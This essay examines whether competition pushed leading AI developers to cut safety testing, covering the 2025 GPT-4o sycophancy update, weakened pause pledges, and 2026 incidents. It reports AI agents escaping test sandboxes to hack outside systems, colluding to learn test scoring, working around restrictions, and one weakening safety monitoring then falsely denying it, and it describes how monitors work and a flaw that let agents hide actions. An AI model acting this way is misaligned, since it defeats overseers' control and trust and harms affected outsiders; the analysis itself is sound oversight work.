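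The Financial Times reported a similar complaint in April 2025. Testers had only days to examine o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling this "reckless".

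OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, pointed to automated testing and said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices were still "really rigorous".

A team given one week instead of six months would have to work about 26 times as fast to do the same amount of testing. Software can do that with a fixed list of questions, because many copies of the test can run at once. An expert who needs several days to learn what a new model is good at, and several more to find a way round its safeguards, can't speed up nearly as much. Automation probably explains only part of the change. OpenAI hasn't published how many planned tests it dropped, a figure that would settle the question.

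A more specific complaint is that OpenAI did not fully keep a promise about safety testing. It had promised to give models extra training on dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen, to see how much harm they could do. The Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, weaker models. OpenAI confirmed that it had not run such a test on GPT-5.5 when it answered a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI said it had instead tested versions of GPT-5.5 without their usual training to refuse harmful requests, which it considers sufficient for a model whose weights it doesn't release. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address the risk that someone steals the weights and trains the model further.

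The survey also asked about outside testers. For their longest continuous access to an unreleased model, two respondents chose more than two weeks rather than the next option, more than three. OpenAI said that outsiders finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Using a model that widely before the tests are finished looks risky after the escapes from test environments in summer 2026, but we can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have waited if it had no rivals.

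### Missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and safety test results. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It had still not published one a week later, but released a short report later in April.

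Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, said that companies that could not keep basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly "in their competitive rush".

If Google did run the tests, however, the delay deprived outsiders of information without reducing the safety work. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had, partly because Google did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

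Politics could also explain the delay. The Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had said that growth should come before safety. This made a promise to the previous White House easier to break, even for a company without competitors. Other developers were also falling short at the time. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks after the launch. It released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Critics found too little detail in Meta's report on Llama 4. Competition and the change of government affected all three companies in the same months, so the pattern fits either explanation.

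### The update that users liked

The best-documented decision concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

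OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

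In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62, but at 50 percent the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60. The result flips at 37.5 percent, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

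OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests it ran before release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings and how much they used it.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None identified the problem as sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. They released it on 24 and 25 April because users in the trial had responded well, and OpenAI later admitted that "this was the wrong call."

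By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's review mentions no rival or deadline, so the episode is weak evidence of a race between companies, but better evidence that commercial pressure can influence decisions even when a company is not in a hurry. A company selling subscriptions wants users to approve of its product and use it often, and here signs of both outweighed the doubts of testers whose job was to notice odd behaviour. However, any organisation can mistakenly trust a measurement over a vague worry, and OpenAI might have listened to the testers if a sycophancy test had supported their doubts.

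The episode also complicates the argument that customers will punish faults, because the trial users preferred the faulty version. Once everyone had it, the problem became obvious within three days, which supports OpenAI's view that developers learn from real use. But flattery is easy to see, and a fault that users neither notice nor dislike could have lasted much longer.

OpenAI responded with more safety work. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user metrics looked good.

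### Promises that depend on rivals

In the same month, OpenAI revised the framework that determines when it may release a dangerous model. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

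Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause proved that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. However, OpenAI had said that before adjusting anything, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

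OpenAI's reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing them. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a second model that might escape from its developer's computers makes it more likely that one will. The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped any safeguard. But critics don't have to infer the motive, because OpenAI itself names a rival's conduct as a possible reason to drop one.

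Anthropic changed a more basic commitment in February 2026. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models. It defines these roughly as models that could double the pace of AI progress.

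| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
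| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No delay |

The last row follows from the other three, though Anthropic doesn't state it. It describes the situation where racing models predict the most danger. The promise to delay therefore stops applying when competition would most tempt a company to break it.

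Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

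In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply to a company without rivals. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without help from government, which had moved slowly.

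Anthropic says that competition helped cause it to weaken its promise, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the company does less safety work. The new policy keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and adds a public report on risks every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some cases. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, though it describes them as targets rather than hard commitments. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

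A company's freedom to pause is worth much less to outsiders than a promise to pause, since every company already has that freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he would rather it drop them openly than quietly just before a release.

An earlier change to the policy is harder to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards and decided that its security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger from models at that level was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little risk. This may be correct, but a company that narrows a standard just as it has to meet it will raise suspicion.

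The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safeguards eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

### What people said when they left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Because he had worked inside both companies, his statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess.

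Coxon warned about the companies' overall direction. The published extracts don't mention a test that Anthropic skipped or a safeguard that it removed, so readers can't tell from them how much safety work competition had displaced. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, which *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies as the difference from earlier resignations. People who stay have more to lose by criticising their employer than people who leave. Anthropic acknowledges the risks of AI and admits that it lacks a clear plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

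Two people left AI companies in February for different reasons. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warning that "the world is in peril." Sharma's letter also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he gave no example and was worried about much more than AI. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand." She objected to a commercial incentive that would exist even without a race between AI companies, since a monopoly would also want the advertising revenue.

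OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same week. This looks like a pattern after Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" and the end of the Superalignment team. However, closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI listed groups working on dangerous capabilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the control of AI systems.

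Safety researchers also move between competitors. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024, so a rival gained his expertise for a while. Competition for staff can also favour safety, because a good reputation helps a company recruit, as Fortune (2024) pointed out after Leike resigned.

Even insiders may know only part of what their company does on safety. A former OpenAI employee described safety procedures to Obsolete as "very siloed" and said they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Someone who sees safety work cut in one team might not know that it grew in another, or vice versa.

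### Staff, money and computing power

In March 2026, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* gave what she called a rough estimate of how many people worked on making AI safe. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

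Mentat points out that "safety staff" has no clear definition. An engineer who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice might count as safety staff or as product staff, and someone guarding model weights might count as neither. The 11,000 presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers could be much higher than 3.4 percent.

A single count of safety staff can't show a decline. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 4,000 while its safety staff grows from 50 to 140, the safety share falls from 5 percent to 3.5 percent, even though nearly three times as many people work on safety. Whether 140 people are enough depends on how much harder the work has become.

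The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff were on their safety teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, which was "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how many people were in them.

Figures on money and computing power are even scarcer. OpenAI broke a promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but that figure covers one team and less than a year. In its survey answers, OpenAI said its nonprofit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That money comes from the foundation's $25 billion commitment, which also covers health and curing diseases, so it isn't a measure of the company's own safety budget.

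### How the safety index grades companies

The institute's July 2026 index is the broadest comparison available. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and the survey, which five companies answered. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew about, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

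| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Four companies' grades fell and one company's rose, but the lower grades don't necessarily show that companies did less safety work, because the assessment also changed. The institute added indicators for major incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI declined to answer the survey for the first time, so the panel had less information. The grades also measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will look much like one that neither tests nor publishes. The institute says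 that it can't verify companies' claims or assess what they spend on protecting model weights.

The Future of Life Institute also isn't neutral about the cause. In its summary of the index, the institute (2026) writes that competitive pressure may reward profits over safety, and that it publishes the grades partly to counter that pressure. The experts' independence reduces the risk of bias in the grades, but the grading doesn't test whether competition made any company worse on safety.

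The ranking doesn't fit well with the simple view that closer competition leads to less safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete most closely at the frontier and have the three best scores, while Mistral is further behind and comes last. The leaders may score better because they are richer or under more scrutiny, or because companies trying to catch up feel more pressure. A single set of grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

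### What would isolate the effect of competition

Competition intensified between 2023 and 2026, but models also became more capable, testing tools improved, companies grew and the US government changed its position on regulation. Any of these could change how long a company tests a model or what it promises. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare how the same company behaves when a rival is close and when it isn't, with everything else as similar as possible.

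The most useful data would be a log of each release that records which tests staff planned, which they completed, the hours and computing power they used, the problems still open at launch, and every change to the launch date. Staff would have to write the plan before any rival made an announcement, because the company could otherwise revise it to match what it did.

Suppose a developer plans to test a coding agent and a voice model for 30 days each, but a rival unexpectedly releases a coding agent. The developer then tests its own agent for 18 days and the voice model for 27. Better tools or a staff shortage might explain the three days cut from both. The other nine days cut from the agent's testing are more likely to reflect the rival's release. One such case would be weak evidence, but the same pattern across dozens of releases would be hard to explain without competition. Researchers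 would also have to count completed tests, since automation can shorten testing without reducing the number of tests.

Sudden interruptions to competition could also help show whether commercial pressure has reduced safety work. When the Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks in June 2026, rivals had one less product to compete with. If they had used the time to test longer, that would suggest they had been rushing because of competition. But the order also gave every developer a new reason to fear the government, which could have led them to test longer too.

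Outsiders can't do this research yet. OpenAI said in its survey answers that outside testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and no company publishes logs of this kind. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors, who could ask for the logs if their contracts allow it.

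## Whether leading AI companies now put safety before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

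Other developers had accidents too. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that Meta had a similar problem with an unreleased model and traced it to a mistake by an independent testing company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

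Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count doesn't include how many tests each model took, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's model is safer.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the safeguards on the July agents, which were not a product, to measure their full hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its commercial models and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI was already more careful with its commercial models than with its own experiments. A company can put safety before release in that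 sense and still cause an accident months before it releases anything.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

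OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Agents often need real tools for this kind of training, so a capable model can do damage during training. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold and ran smaller ones first to see how the model behaved.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and it admits that it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

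OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, long enough to make 1,200 changes at the rate of the hospital's faulty agent, which changed 20 patient records a minute.

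OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company uses a fixed number of machines only for monitored work, it can do about 17 percent less of that work, because what took 100 units of computing power now takes 120. If monitored work made up only 30 percent of a company's computing, for example, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total.

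A recurring cost of this size is stronger evidence of a change than the two-week pause, which lasted about 4 percent of a year. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI says stricter security also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure.

### Whether the accident caused the pause

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Another reason to slow down was early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model, which was not involved in the July attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

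OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, already required safeguards during development of a Critical model, even if the company did not plan to release it. So OpenAI can fairly say that it followed a rule it had written before the accident. This counts for more than a promise made afterwards, especially since the same framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to careless rivals.

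But the framework can't explain the first stoppage, which the July attack clearly caused. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest research immediately after the attack and didn't decide that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. The attack probably also made managers more willing to apply the rule strictly a few weeks later, though nobody outside the company can tell how they would have applied it without the attack.

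### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that the model might be rated Critical. By then the company had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model was the first to need stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

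OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. These limits also block some legitimate security work by businesses and government agencies, so OpenAI gave up something customers wanted. It still released its most dangerous model to the public within a month. Astra was already on sale when Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the model's misbehaviour in simulations.

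In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had announced stronger isolation from the internet only weeks earlier, so the new barriers were either incomplete or badly configured. OpenAI did contain the incident, though, and accepted the interruption to fix the cause.

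During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without realising it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, so other companies also benefited from the pause.

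On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI now sometimes puts safety before a release. The company had a launch planned and rivals ready to take its customers, and no law required it to cancel. But the decision made some commercial sense, since a hospital would not want an agent that lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after July, and another accident could have cost it far more than a month of sales. It would be more surprising if a danger to strangers led a company to withhold a model that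 its customers liked.

The cancellation didn't slow OpenAI's products for long. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in November, so customers got a replacement about a month after the cancelled model's planned release date.

### What happened to the largest run

OpenAI has not published a clear account of what happened to the large training run it held back in August. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, without internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that this included reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. Neither report identifies the August run.

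*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI invited METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its "largest reinforcement learning run to date". METR can examine versions of the model saved during the run, so at least part of the run has taken place. It could be the run OpenAI held back, an earlier run that was the largest only because that one was still on hold, or a later run with a new design.

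The run seems more likely to have been delayed than cancelled, because OpenAI said in August that it was gathering evidence "before proceeding" and has since lifted its general pause. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing when the run restarted and what evidence persuaded managers to allow it. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether the run met the standard the company set in August or whether the standard changed.

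### Who can stop a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence its staff should assemble before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

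According to 卜's Chinese summary of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, for instance, agents search for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and staff fix them before the model learns to cheat. They also check whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Staff must keep tamper-proof records of what agents do so that investigators can later reconstruct an accident.

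A colleague then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The safety case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The new guidelines let the head of safety stop a run even if the head of research wants it to continue. This veto could matter a good deal, because under the Preparedness Framework an internal safety group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can reject.

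If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judge independently, at least one will spot it seven times out of eight. Executives who read the same document and work for the same company are not independent, so they provide weaker protection. The guidelines are meant to correct for this by making leaders' performance reviews depend partly on safety. That would help only if a leader who delayed a profitable model could still get a good review.

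OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them. They are a detailed plan, but the first public record of a veto, or of an overruled objection documented in a dissent report, would be better evidence of their effect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and says that the stricter requirements are slowing releases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. At 20 changes a minute, the hospital's agent would make about 12 changes in that time. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so this safeguard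 does not shorten the time needed to notice a problem.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organisations would examine its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research (a safety research group), Transluce (a research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models).

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a finding, though Apollo may then explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

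The rules for conversations with staff are tighter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a monitor's warning, Apollo can publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over the kind of evidence that would embarrass it most.

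Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

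Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but he thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an examiner.

Outside assessors have already proved useful. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two groups had not verified this. A company that uses a fifth more computing power to run a monitor has good reason to want outsiders to test whether it can be evaded.

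The known tasks of Apollo, Goodfire and METR concern models and monitors, and don't include comparing planned tests with completed ones. The assessors may therefore learn much about OpenAI's safeguards without learning whether the company cut testing short to meet a launch date.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic made its most expensive choice in April 2026, before the summer's accidents, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. It did so because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and it gave up revenue it could have earned from other customers. In June, it released a safer version to the public, and its product head, Dianne Penn, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

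A restricted release also helps the developer commercially, because it advertises the model's power and brings close contact with large companies that may later buy more. Even so, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model before that model had caused any public disaster, which is hard to explain as damage control.

Anthropic was less cautious about its own tests. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own safety guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, Anthropic had begun disclosing break-ins by its models. On 9 October, it reported that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around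 a restriction when it should have stopped.

Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, an offline test can't fully show how a hospital's agent will behave on the real websites it will have to cope with. Anthropic could have taken this sort of precaution in July, when OpenAI's accident showed what a badly isolated test could lead to.

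Anthropic was the first to promise outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI followed. Competition seems to have pushed both companies to at least promise more safety work. According to NPR, a November report by METR, an outside evaluator, on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models led some people in the field to call for regulation of the practice.

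### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have said much less about what they changed. Google and Meta confirmed their incidents. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the voluntary White House accord and agreed to hire outside auditors.

None of the three has announced a step that required as clear a sacrifice as OpenAI's monitoring or Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview. They may have made such sacrifices in private, but there is little reason to assume that xAI did, since it had very few safety staff in March and refused to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

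Axios found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models first to selected partners and slowing others, but that neither was stopping. The evidence of a change is fairly good for these two companies but weak for their main American competitors, so it is misleading to speak of a shift across the whole industry.

### What the public learned late

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to a November report in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

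OpenAI may not have known about the breach for much of that time. It began a broad review of its agents' activity after the July attack, and its earlier monitoring had gaps. Not knowing would make the delay less dishonest, but it would mean that an agent could enter a government system without its developer noticing for weeks. Either explanation is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had put safety first before the summer.

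By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. These numbers look bad partly because OpenAI searched its records and published what it found. A developer that didn't search would have fewer cases to report. The dates matter more than the total because most of the cases came before the July attack, which was therefore not the first warning.

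In two further and more worrying cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI considered harmless over-persistence a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's new safety measures depend heavily on monitoring, so an agent that switches it off can defeat several of them at once.

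Anthropic was also slow. In July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, affected outsiders should hear about a serious incident as soon as possible.

### Customers and investors

Competition can hurt a careful company only if its customers leave. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they may not have cancelled their subscriptions. The alternatives had also had accidents that summer.

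Limiting a model's abilities may cost a company more revenue than delaying its release, because the limits remain after release. Security teams that couldn't use Astra for legitimate work had a practical reason to consider competitors' models. OpenAI may have won back some of this business when it released GPT-6 Cyber for security work two months after Astra.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. OpenAI was proposing that developers slow down under common rules, and a company that wants such rules has reason to stress how much it loses by acting alone. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many customers left or how many contracts went to a rival during the pause.

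Investors' reactions are even harder to measure. A company's value can rise during a pause because people expect its next model to be good, or fall because of a lawsuit or the price of computing power. Safety expertise may have become valuable in itself. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such a price would suggest that OpenAI expected to gain from understanding its models better, though that knowledge also helps a developer make them more capable.

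### Before and after harm

A company that acts only after an accident may be learning from it or limiting the damage to its reputation. Sorting the main safety steps by cost and timing makes it easier to see what each one proves.

| Step | Visible cost to the company | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on developing Critical models | None until a model reached that level | April 2025, before the accidents |
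| Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview | Sales to everyone left out | April 2026, before the accidents |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Research time | After its July and September incidents |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | About 20 percent of the computing power monitored | After July |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October launch | After July, but before this model reached customers |
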